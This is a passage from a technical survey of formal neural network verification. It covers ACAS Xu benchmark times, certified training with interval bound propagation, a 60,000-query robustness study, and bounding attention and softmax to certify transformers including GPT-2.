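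The published running times are listed by instance number, without property names, but the results follow the order of the properties. The first 45 are all proofs, as expected for property 1, and the last six match Reluplex's results for properties 5 to 10 wherever Reluplex finished. The following comparison of the single-network properties assumes this order.

| Property | Answer in 2026 | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
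|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | proof | 5.4 hours | 3.2 s | 5.9 s |
| 6 | proof | 50 hours | 10.3 s | 8.4 s |
| 7 | counterexample | timeout | 1.8 s | 1.5 s |
| 8 | counterexample | 11 hours | 1.4 s | 1.3 s |
| 9 | proof | 28 hours | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 10 | proof | 5.5 hours | 1.6 s | 4.6 s |

Where times are available for both years, the newer tools are 3,000 to 50,000 times as fast. Property 1 had averaged 2.7 hours and timed out on four networks, but PyRAT took only 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the 45 networks. These times exclude startup, which adds 7.5 seconds for PyRAT, longer than most of its proofs take. Property 2 on one network appears to be among the hardest instances. Only five of the thirteen tools could prove it, taking 12.9 to 67 seconds.

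The 2017 and 2026 results also differ on property 2. Katz and colleagues tested it on 36 networks and reported 35 counterexamples and one proof. The corresponding instances in 2026 have 34 counterexamples and two proofs, and at least five tools agree on each proof. One of the 2017 counterexamples may have been wrong, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, which its developers say does not guarantee soundness. A small difference in how the competition encodes the property could also explain the discrepancy.

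Much of the speed-up came early. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) already mention ACAS Xu verification times of under a second in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*.

### Where the speed came from

Nobody has rerun the 2017 experiments with one improvement added at a time, but the tools in the 2026 competition differ enough to give a rough idea of what each improvement contributes.

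Most of the gain on false properties comes from attacks. Reluplex used the same search for counterexamples and proofs, and took an average of 39 minutes to find each counterexample it reported on property 2. In 2026, SuperSimple, the baseline without case splits, used a gradient attack to find 38 of the 47 counterexamples, most within a few seconds.

SuperSimple uses linear bounds, which are better than those Reluplex got from a form of interval arithmetic on its equations. Linear bounds alone were enough for 54 of the 139 proofs. All 54 seem to be for properties 3 and 4, which cover fairly narrow regions, and none for property 1, which covers every direction and heading of the intruder. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, also adopted linear bounds. Bak and colleagues report that by 2021 it was tightening its bounds with DeepPoly before it began to search.

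The other 85 proofs need splits, and with five inputs it is practical to split the input region itself. If the output bound is a linear function of the inputs and each input contributes equally to its width, halving one input's range removes a tenth of the width, and halving all five ranges removes half of it and produces 32 smaller boxes. Smaller boxes also improve the relaxation because fewer ReLUs are unstable on them.

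Several tools have input splitting built in. OVAL, which took part in VNN-COMP 2021, could switch to it for networks with few inputs. MN-BaB had an input-splitting mode in 2022 (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT uses input splitting on smaller networks and that CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

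The proofs don't require input splitting or a graphics processor, though. nnenum, which splits ReLUs and ran on 64 processor cores alone, completed all 139 in 2026, taking 36 seconds for property 6. Even if Reluplex ran on one core in 2017 and its work could have been spread perfectly over 64, it would have taken 47 minutes. Better algorithms and faster cores would then account for the remaining speedup of almost 80 times.

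The effect of tuning is harder to isolate. The ten properties and the networks have been public since 2017, so teams can run the exact test instances before entering, unlike on benchmarks that draw new images each year. Müller and colleagues note that the MN-BaB team chose its mode by hand for each benchmark. But NeuralSAT, whose developers say it needs no tuning, solved 183 of the 186 instances in 2026 and failed to find three counterexamples. Tuning may therefore matter mostly for the last few instances, although NeuralSAT's developers had years to test their design on these networks.

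The extended track in 2026 included a newer benchmark, isomorphic-acasxu, with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck solved 38. These three tools tie on the old properties, so either the new ones are harder or the teams had less time to prepare for them.

### Why five inputs make such a difference

The image classifiers in the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark have 3,072 inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel. If all inputs again contribute equally, halving the range of one input narrows the output bound by about 0.016%, compared with 10% for ACAS Xu. Halving every input's range once would create $2^{3072}$ boxes.

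Few inputs also help a verifier that splits ReLUs. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between on and off along a flat boundary in the input space. In five dimensions, 50 such boundaries can create at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{50}{i}=2{,}369{,}936$$

regions, so at most about 2.4 million on/off patterns of that layer can occur, out of $2^{50}$ conceivable ones. The verifier can discard the rest once its bounds are tight enough to expose the contradictions. With 50 or more inputs, all $2^{50}$ patterns can occur. Later layers complicate the count, but the limit on the first layer helps to explain how searches 50 splits deep could finish at all in 2017.

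The competition results fit this account. Nine tools solved at least 95% of the ACAS Xu instances. Seven of them also have results on CIFAR-100, where the time limit is 100 seconds. Those results range from 80% for α,β-CROWN down to 24.5% for ACT, which solved 95.7% of ACAS Xu. The CIFAR-100 networks have more inputs and are also much larger, and both differences contribute to the gap. The gap would be smaller on a random sample of images, because the benchmark leaves out the easiest ones.

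## 60,000 robustness queries on classifiers trained to be verified

A verifier can't split up the input region of an image classifier as it does for ACAS Xu, because an image has thousands of inputs. Researchers can instead use certified training, which makes the network easier to verify but usually lowers its standard accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen ran the 60,000 queries behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark on six such networks. α,β-CROWN left only 5% of them undecided after 1,000 seconds each, but that is enough to leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust.

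### Training on an upper bound

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network scores the wrong class above the correct one. With two classes, the usual loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. The loss is close to 0 when $m$ is large and positive, and it grows steadily as $m$ falls below 0.

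To make a network robust, one would like to reduce the highest loss anywhere in the ball around each training image. Computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification, and training would need it millions of times. Researchers therefore replace it with something easier to compute. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point $x_{\text{adv}}$ that an attack has found, which can't exceed the true maximum. Certified training uses a loss $L_{\text{ver}}$ that can't fall below it:

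$$L(x_{\text{adv}})\;\le\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x')\;\le\;L_{\text{ver}}.$$

To get $L_{\text{ver}}$, the training program computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, as an incomplete verifier would, and puts that bound into the loss formula in place of the margin. Reducing $L_{\text{ver}}$ raises the bound, and once the bound is above zero, the network is provably robust at that image.

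The leading methods compute the bound with interval arithmetic, a technique called interval bound propagation (IBP). Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call this perhaps surprising, since intervals are a loose approximation. But training can change the weights until a loose bound is good enough, whereas a verifier works with fixed weights. For example, the earlier network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ is 0 everywhere, although intervals show only that $y\le 1$. If training multiplies both terms by 0.2, the output is still 0 everywhere, but intervals now give $y\le 0.2$, which proves the property without splitting.

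In a larger network, the half-width of a neuron's interval before the ReLU is the sum of its inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Training on $L_{\text{ver}}$ therefore shrinks the weights on inputs that can vary within the ball. Narrower intervals contain zero less often, so fewer neurons are unstable. Proofs then take less computation for other verifiers too, including those that use linear bounds and split on ReLUs, because they have fewer neurons to split on.

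The same pressure lowers standard accuracy. Some of the loss comes from robustness itself, since a network that must ignore small changes to every pixel can't rely on faint patterns, even when they help distinguish a cat from a dog. The rest probably comes from the looseness of the interval arithmetic bound, which also penalises patterns that the network could have used safely.

### Mixing in an attack

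Training on the interval bound alone is hard to start because an untrained network's bounds are very wide. The original IBP method gradually increased the radius over hundreds of passes through the training data while moving from the ordinary loss to the verified loss. CROWN-IBP tightened the final layer's bound with CROWN's linear relaxation and kept interval bounds for the earlier layers. Later work shortened the schedule with better starting weights and regularisation.

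More recent methods give up the requirement that the training loss be an upper bound. SABR runs an attack and then propagates intervals through a small box around the point it finds, instead of through the whole ball. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), takes a weighted average:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L(x_{\text{adv}})+\alpha\,L_{\text{ver}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

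Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure IBP. This α is unrelated to the slope in the linear bounds and to the α in the name α,β-CROWN.

Suppose that the smallest margin in the ball is 1, the attack finds a point with a margin of 1.3, and intervals guarantee only that the margin is at least −2. The true worst-case loss is 0.31, the attack's loss is 0.24 and the verified loss is 2.13. The attack's loss is slightly below the true value, while the verified loss is nearly seven times as large as the true value. An α of about 0.04 would give the true value for this image. Researchers don't know the true value during training, so they try several values of α and measure the resulting networks.

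The average can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The proof comes from a verifier run on the trained network, so it is still sound. But the verifier has more work to do, because a network trained with a small α may be robust on many images where interval bounds can't prove it, and those images need branch and bound.

### The CORA networks

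The CORA benchmark in VNN-COMP seems well suited to measuring how much the training method affects the computation a proof requires. The CORA verifier's team trained one architecture, with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For each dataset, it trained one network in the ordinary way, one with IBP and one with its own set-based method. That method is in the same family as IBP but propagates zonotopes, shapes that keep some of the dependencies between neurons that intervals lose. The time limit averages 30 seconds per instance because the team wants to encourage fast verification.

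In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 152 of the 180 instances, but Ladner and colleagues give only totals for all nine networks together, so we can't use them to compare the three training methods. The winner found 127 counterexamples and only 25 proofs. If each network has 20 instances, as the counts suggest, at most 60 of those counterexamples come from the three ordinary networks and at least 67 from the 120 instances on networks trained for robustness, so most of the properties are false even there. The benchmark mostly measures how well tools find counterexamples, and even SuperSimple solved only five fewer instances than the winner.

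*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) breaks down its results by training method and concludes that IBP training fails on CIFAR-10 and that adversarial training works much better there. The evidence for this is weak because the IBP network was trained at a radius of 2/255 and the adversarial one at 8/255, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of the radius. The MNIST results also contain an apparent error. The share of images verified for the IBP network rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08, although a network that is robust in a large ball is also robust in every smaller ball inside it. Kaulen's networks show that methods based on IBP can work on CIFAR-10.

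### Six networks and 10,000 images each

Kaulen trained the six networks with MTL-IBP. Three use CNN-7, the standard convolutional architecture in certified training, and three use a wider version of it. Four classify CIFAR-10 images, two at an L∞ radius of 2/255 and two at 8/255. The other two classify TinyImageNet images at 1/255.

He then ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images per network. The table gives his results, as Ladner and colleagues report them. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the share of images where the network is both correct and robust.

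| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
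| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The overall timeout rate of 4.99% slightly understates the task's difficulty because it includes queries that need no search. These are the queries on images that the networks misclassify before any perturbation, which the standard accuracies imply are about 23,300 of the 60,000. Of the roughly 36,700 queries on correctly classified images, 8.2% timed out.

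On CIFAR-10, timeouts for CNN-7 fall from 6.58% to 1.34% when the radius goes from 2/255 to 8/255, even though a larger radius makes a fixed network harder to verify. This is probably because Kaulen trained each network for its own radius, and training for 8/255 constrains the weights much more. The 8/255 network misclassifies 43% of unperturbed images, 26 percentage points more than the 2/255 network, so certified training has made the remaining proofs feasible mainly by producing a worse classifier.

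The 2,994 queries that timed out ran for 1,000 seconds each without producing an answer. Together they took about 832 hours, or nearly five weeks on one machine.

### Which network is more robust?

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 66.04% and the wide one 60.28%. These figures leave out images whose queries timed out, some of which may also be robust. The true share of images on which the network is correct and robust is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the ordinary network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. The wide network could be worse by as much as 12.3 percentage points or better by as much as 8.6, so certified accuracy alone doesn't show which network is more robust.

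α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples for nearly the same share of images on both networks, 10.9% on the ordinary one and 10.8% on the wide one (standard accuracy minus the last column of the table). The wide network classifies slightly more images correctly, and its certified accuracy is lower only because the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images.

The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs. At 8/255 the ordinary network's range is 35.49% to 36.83% and the wide one's is 34.60% to 35.92%. On TinyImageNet the ranges are 27.81% to 30.17% and 28.35% to 32.36%. So even though the property is exactly defined and one of the strongest available verifiers had over 15 minutes per image, we can't tell which network is more robust in any of the three comparisons.

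Certified accuracy is still the right measure for someone who needs a guarantee, because an image has no guarantee unless its robustness has been proved. It is less suitable for comparing networks.

### The 60 competition instances

For the competition, Kaulen took ten queries from each network: two that had finished within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33, including one counterexample that α,β-CROWN missed. NeuralSAT solved 20 and PyRAT 16, while SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs. Together the tools solved 39 instances, and 21 remain open.

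The published results list the instances by number only. They seem to follow the order of Kaulen's categories within each block of ten, since the first four in every block were solved and most failures are at the end. The table below assumes that order and counts an instance as solved if any tool solved it.

| Running time in Kaulen's study | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
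| up to 10 s | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 to 100 s | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 18 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| timeout | 18 | 0 | 3 | 15 |

The tools proved none of the 18 former timeouts, but they found counterexamples for three of them. Vibecheck took between 2 and 9 seconds for each. SuperSimple found two of the three with an ordinary gradient attack, in 10 and 31 seconds. If the order is as it seems, α,β-CROWN's standard configuration had spent 1,000 seconds on each of these images without finding a counterexample. Other timeouts in the study may also have counterexamples, in which case the upper ends of the ranges above are too high. Three cases out of 18 are too few to estimate by how much, or to tell whether the correction would favour the ordinary networks or the wide ones.

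Six instances in the third row remained unsolved, though all were solvable in Kaulen's study. Shorter time limits, different hardware or a different configuration may explain the difference.

### The best certified accuracies

Kaulen's six networks reach certified accuracies of 66% at 2/255 and 35% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 28% at 1/255 on TinyImageNet. Kaulen describes them as state of the art, so these figures are a fair indication of what certified training could do in 2026. They are for L∞ balls and don't cover methods that certify L2 balls.

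A single certified accuracy can mislead, because one can usually raise it by accepting a lower standard accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. For each training method and each combination of images and radius, they trained 300 networks, using an optimiser to choose each network's settings based on earlier results. Running α,β-CROWN on all of them would have taken too much computation, so they used fast incomplete verifiers during the search. They then ran complete verification, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds, only on a selection of the best networks.

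Kaulen and colleagues improved on earlier work more at small radii than at large ones. Their reference for 2025 is CTBench, in which Mao, Balauca and Vechev tuned the main methods on a common implementation. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues used SABR to beat the best earlier results by more than one percentage point in both standard and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, they gained about two points in both with MTL-IBP. At 8/255 they often failed to raise certified accuracy, though they found networks with similar certified accuracy and higher standard accuracy. All four methods they compared, including the original IBP, contribute to the combined front at that radius. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, with only marginal improvements since IBP training began.

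A faster verifier would probably not help much at 8/255, where few queries time out. Even if it proved the network robust on every image that timed out in Kaulen's study, certified accuracy for CNN-7 would rise by only 1.3 percentage points, to 36.8%. The verifier already resolves almost all the images, and for 20% of them it finds a counterexample even though the network classified the original image correctly. The obstacle at this radius is training a network that is both accurate and robust. At 2/255, however, better verification could add as much as 14 points to the wide network's certified accuracy.

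Even the published accuracies are probably somewhat too high. Researchers in this area commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images, which lets the settings fit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to keep them comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images in place of the test set. The resulting fronts were worse at both radii. They attribute this to overestimation in the earlier results, though training on fewer images could also explain part of the drop if the held-out fifth was never added back to the training data. Kaulen used the same software library for his six networks, so their accuracies may be inflated in the same way.

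### Shorter limits, early stopping and automatic tuning

Most of the computing time in these studies goes to queries that have already run for a long time. Lowering the time limit per query from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut complete verification of the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours, so 84% of the time had gone to queries after their first 100 seconds. For SABR, the total fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving on CIFAR-10 as more than an order of magnitude, but these figures give factors of 6.3 and 7.0. The shorter limit left the Pareto fronts on CIFAR-10 unchanged, but TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

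They conclude that the field should train networks that need little compute to verify, and stop using ever longer time limits to gain a few more proofs. In his benchmark proposal, Kaulen instead calls complete verification a major bottleneck for further progress and asks for faster verifiers. Both positions can hold, depending on the purpose. A limit of 100 seconds is enough to rank training methods by certified accuracy, but even 1,000 seconds wouldn't settle whether the wide network at 2/255 is more robust than the ordinary one.

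A fixed time limit also stops slow queries that would have succeeded with more time. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025), Kaulen, König and Hoos instead study how to decide during a run whether to stop it. At best, a rule that stopped every doomed run in the 60,000-query study after 100 seconds would have saved about 750 of the 832 hours without losing any proofs. The same 2,994 images would have remained undecided, so early stopping reduces the time needed to measure certified accuracy but does not increase that accuracy.

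Better settings could change the answers themselves. A modern verifier has many options, such as how long to attack before trying a proof, which neurons to split and how long to spend tightening each bound. In *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026), Kaulen and Hoos used a program to search for good combinations of these options. König and colleagues had earlier done something similar for mixed-integer programming, combining several complementary solver settings into a portfolio.

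The competition results suggest that a user who knew in advance which method suits which query could save a good deal of time. On three of the instances in the group that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, NeuralSAT needed about 14 seconds for a proof, while α,β-CROWN needed nearly 70 and Vibecheck about 240. Yet NeuralSAT could not prove 11 instances in the benchmark that α,β-CROWN proved, and it proved none that α,β-CROWN had failed to prove. No tool proved any of the instances that appear to be former timeouts, so choosing among the 2026 tools as their developers had set them up would not have been enough for those.

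## Transformers, from small vision models to language models

The classifiers in Kaulen's study combine affine steps with ReLUs, and a verifier can enclose each ReLU between straight lines. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to bound because they also multiply and divide computed values by one another. The transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 had at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN still failed to prove 77 of the 200 instances on them. Researchers have applied similar methods to language models with hundreds of millions of parameters, but mostly to prove something weaker than local robustness of the whole model.

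### What attention computes

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and square patches in an image. It represents each token by a vector of numbers. For text this vector comes from a table and is known as the token's embedding. An attention head then combines information from different tokens. For each token $i$ it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all affine functions of the token's vector, and from these

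$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{a_{il}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j s_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The score $a_{ij}$ compares token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $o_i$ is the average of the values under these weights.

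An affine layer multiplies an uncertain value by a fixed weight, so linear bounds stay linear. Attention multiplies pairs of values that both change with the input, first the query and the key, then the weight $s_{ij}$ and the value $v_j$.

### Planes around a product

Suppose that the bounds so far put $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Neither $x-l_x$ nor $y-l_y$ can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying it out gives a plane that lies below $xy$ everywhere in the box:

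$$(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad xy\;\ge\; l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y.$$

The other three pairs of non-negative differences give a second lower plane and two upper ones:

$$xy\ge u_y x+u_x y-u_x u_y,\qquad xy\le l_y x+u_x y-u_x l_y,\qquad xy\le u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y.$$

Optimisation researchers call these planes the McCormick envelope. Like the triangle around a ReLU, they enclose the tightest convex region that contains the graph.

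If $x$ and $y$ both range from −1 to 1, the lower planes are $-x-y-1$ and $x+y-1$. At $x=y=0$ the product is 0, but both planes give −1. This gap of 1 is the widest in the box, and in general the widest gap is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the gap, whereas doubling the width of a ReLU's input range only doubles its gap. At a very small radius the product is easier to bound than the ReLU, but the ranges usually widen from layer to layer. The gaps also add up, since each score in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a sum of 64 products.

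The planes also treat $x$ and $y$ as independent, although a query and a key can depend on the same input. If both equal some number $t$ between −1 and 1, their product is $t^2$, which is never negative. But the lower planes become $-2t-1$ and $2t-1$, which both equal −1 at $t=0$, so they give a lower bound of −1, the same as interval arithmetic.

Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so a verifier can tune the weighting as it tunes the slope of a ReLU's lower bound. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters for the inner products in attention.

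### Softmax and normalisation

Each softmax weight depends on all the scores, and bounding each weight separately loses the fact that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, which lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal at 0.5, so they don't prove that the first is the largest. But the three lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest by 0.2.

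Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply in every layer, subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the vector's standard deviation. The divisor varies with the input, and if the computed bounds allow it to come close to 0, the bound on the quotient becomes very large. However, no entry of a normalised vector with $d$ entries can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value, which is 27.7 for GPT-2, where $d$ is 768. This limit caps the bounds, but it is the same for every sentence and radius, so it proves little about any particular input.

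Batch normalisation avoids the problem. After training, it uses a fixed mean and a fixed standard deviation, so it is just another affine step.

### Branching on a product

Splitting helps with products as it does with ReLUs. In the example with $xy=t^2$, splitting the range of $t$ at 0 is enough to show that the product is never negative. For $t$ between 0 and 1, both lower limits are 0 and the first lower plane becomes $xy\ge 0$. For $t$ between −1 and 0, both upper limits are 0 and the second lower plane gives the same bound.

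*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduced GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to nonlinear functions in general, including the sigmoid, the sine and multiplication. GenBaB picks a value inside the network that enters a nonlinear function, splits that value's range in two, and computes new bounds for each part. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN now includes GenBaB.

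The obvious place to split a ReLU is at 0, where it bends, because it is exactly linear on either side. Smooth functions have no such point, so GenBaB looks up good splitting points in a table computed in advance for each function. To choose which value to split, it estimates how much each candidate would tighten the result, using linear bounds it has already computed. This is faster than trying every split in full.

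A split on a smooth function also leaves some error. On the half from 0 to 1, $t^2$ is 0.25 at $t=0.5$, while both lower planes are 0 there. Halving the ranges of both factors again cuts the largest gap to a quarter, but no finite number of splits removes it. A proof needs the remaining error to be smaller than the margin, so properties that hold only narrowly can require very many splits.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* studies whether any input satisfies a given condition on a transformer encoder's output, which is a broader problem than local robustness. It finds this problem undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists commonly analyse, so no complete method can exist for it in that setting. With the fixed-width arithmetic that real computers use, the problem becomes decidable but remains hard. The undecidability result doesn't directly apply to local robustness queries,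 because they fix the length of the input and restrict it to a small region.

### The ViT benchmark

The competition's ViT benchmark consists of two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three transformer layers. They use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, which is one of the operations that are hard to bound. The property to verify is local robustness at an L∞ radius of 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances (61.5%) in 2026. ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed to have verified all 200, but that is so far above the competition winner's result that it needs checking.

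The proposers had filtered out instances that were easy to prove robust or had easily found counterexamples. The 123 proofs therefore mostly measure how much tuned slopes and branching add, and many of the 77 unproven instances may well be robust.

The same team filtered easy proofs out of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the remaining instances. The two-layer ViT was no easier to verify, even though it has only 0.3 MB of weights and one of the CIFAR-100 networks has about 95 MB. Attention is a likely reason. The comparison isn't quite fair to the transformers, because the CIFAR-100 results can include counterexamples that the ViT filter would have removed.

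### Sentiment classifiers and word embeddings

Language models add a difficulty because words are discrete and can't be changed by 1/255 as pixel values can. Researchers usually perturb the words' embeddings instead. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the ball then contains every set of vectors within distance $\varepsilon$ of the review's embeddings.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues worked out linear bounds for self-attention in 2020, in the style of CROWN. A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues built DeepT, which uses zonotopes. In the notation of *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which applies zonotopes to fairness certificates, a zonotope is the set of all points

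$$c+\sum_{j}\beta_j\,g_j,\qquad -1\le\beta_j\le 1,$$

with a centre $c$ and fixed vectors $g_j$. Neurons that share a factor $\beta_j$ move together, which is how a zonotope records their dependence. DeepT's developers reported certified radii on average 28 times those of the best earlier method. They were also the first to prove transformers robust on long sentences in which any synonym may replace each word. Checking every combination of synonyms one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

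### Certificates for GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues extend zonotopes by allowing products of the factors, which keeps the score $q_i\cdot k_j$ an exact quadratic polynomial as long as no layer normalisation comes before it. In the earlier example, $t$ is itself a factor $\beta$ and the product is $\beta^2$, which must lie between 0 and 1, so the exact lower bound of 0 follows without a split. But multiplying two polynomials of 1,000 terms each can give up to a million terms, so the method has to merge the smaller ones into a cruder error term.

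Carrying such sets through one layer after another fails quickly, and on GPT-2's second layer it certified nothing. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore approximate all the earlier layers at once by a linear function around the given input, plus a remainder for the error. The linear function uses the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian), which for GPT-2 has 6,144 columns, one for each of the 768 coordinates of each of eight tokens. They keep the 128 largest columns and add the others to the remainder.

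Most of their results are about attention rather than the model's output. The property is that the same token keeps the highest attention weight under every permitted change to the embeddings. The table gives the percentage of queries certified at the stated L∞ radius. The column "no violation found" gives the percentage for which random sampling and gradient attacks found no violation, which is an upper limit on the percentage any sound method could certify.

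| Model and property | Radius | Certified | No violation found | CROWN | Intervals | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second-layer attention | 0.002 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 51.2 | 3.8 | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), first-layer attention | 0.001 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 5 s |
| GPT-2, second-layer attention | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 | 0.2 | 26.9 | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million), second-layer attention | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 | 0.8 | 10.7 | 45 min |
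| BERT-tiny, sentiment of the sentence | 0.002 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 80.0 | – | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2, next token among 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90.0 | 90.0 | – | – | 18 s |

On GPT-2's second layer, CROWN does much worse than interval arithmetic, although it usually does better. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, whose linear bounds explode when CROWN substitutes backwards through it. GPT-2 medium has less than three times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its second-layer certificates took about 120 times as long, at half the radius.

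The result in the last row compares the predicted token with only the other 19 most likely of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so it doesn't show local robustness for the whole language model. When a bound for all the remaining tokens was included, the number of certified inputs fell from 45 of 50 to 20 of 50.

Even those 20 are not strictly proofs. For every result beyond the first layer, Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimated the remainder from samples and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor, which was 2 for GPT-2's output. They call the results sound, and an attack on 450 combinations of input and radius found no counterexample, but sampling can miss the worst case, as it would with the narrow spike in the toy network. They also derive a remainder bound that needs no sampling. On a small four-layer test transformer, it was at least 75 times the sampled estimate, so using it on GPT-2 would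 probably leave few certificates beyond the first layer. The first-layer results need no such remainder, so they are real proofs about GPT-2, but they cover only that layer's attention, not the model's answer.

### One layer at a time

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model" and check GPT-2 layer by layer instead. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often train a second, simpler network to reproduce the values at some layer, and then interpret that network. Ladner and Althoff prove upper bounds on how far the simpler network's output can differ from those values over a set of perturbed inputs, which is a different property from local robustness. For an early layer of GPT-2, they proved a difference of less than 1 in every coordinate, but the bounds for later layers were much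 larger. An attack also found large differences in the later layers, so the bounds there are not large only because they are loose.

Ladner and Althoff built each layer's set of permitted inputs from the values that sample sentences produce there. A proof for layer 6 therefore covers only the set chosen for layer 6, which may not include all the values that permitted changes to the original sentence can produce there. Joining the proofs would require showing that each layer's outputs stay inside the next layer's set. They report that their sets are still too small for this, by a factor of five at layer 6. They also verified replacement networks for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, but again one component at a time.

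### Memory and tightness

A model too large for one graphics processor can be split across several. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted α,β-CROWN to use two techniques from large-model training and tested them on two processors with 48 GB of memory each.

Tensor parallelism gives each processor half of every weight matrix and half of the work. On a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB per processor. But in deeper networks, the implementation uses interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate bounds to avoid communication between the processors. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 on an MNIST network with layers of 256 neurons, labelled 256×4, and by up to 792 on the deeper 256×6. A bound moved by 792 is still sound, but it is too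 loose to prove a typical margin between class scores.

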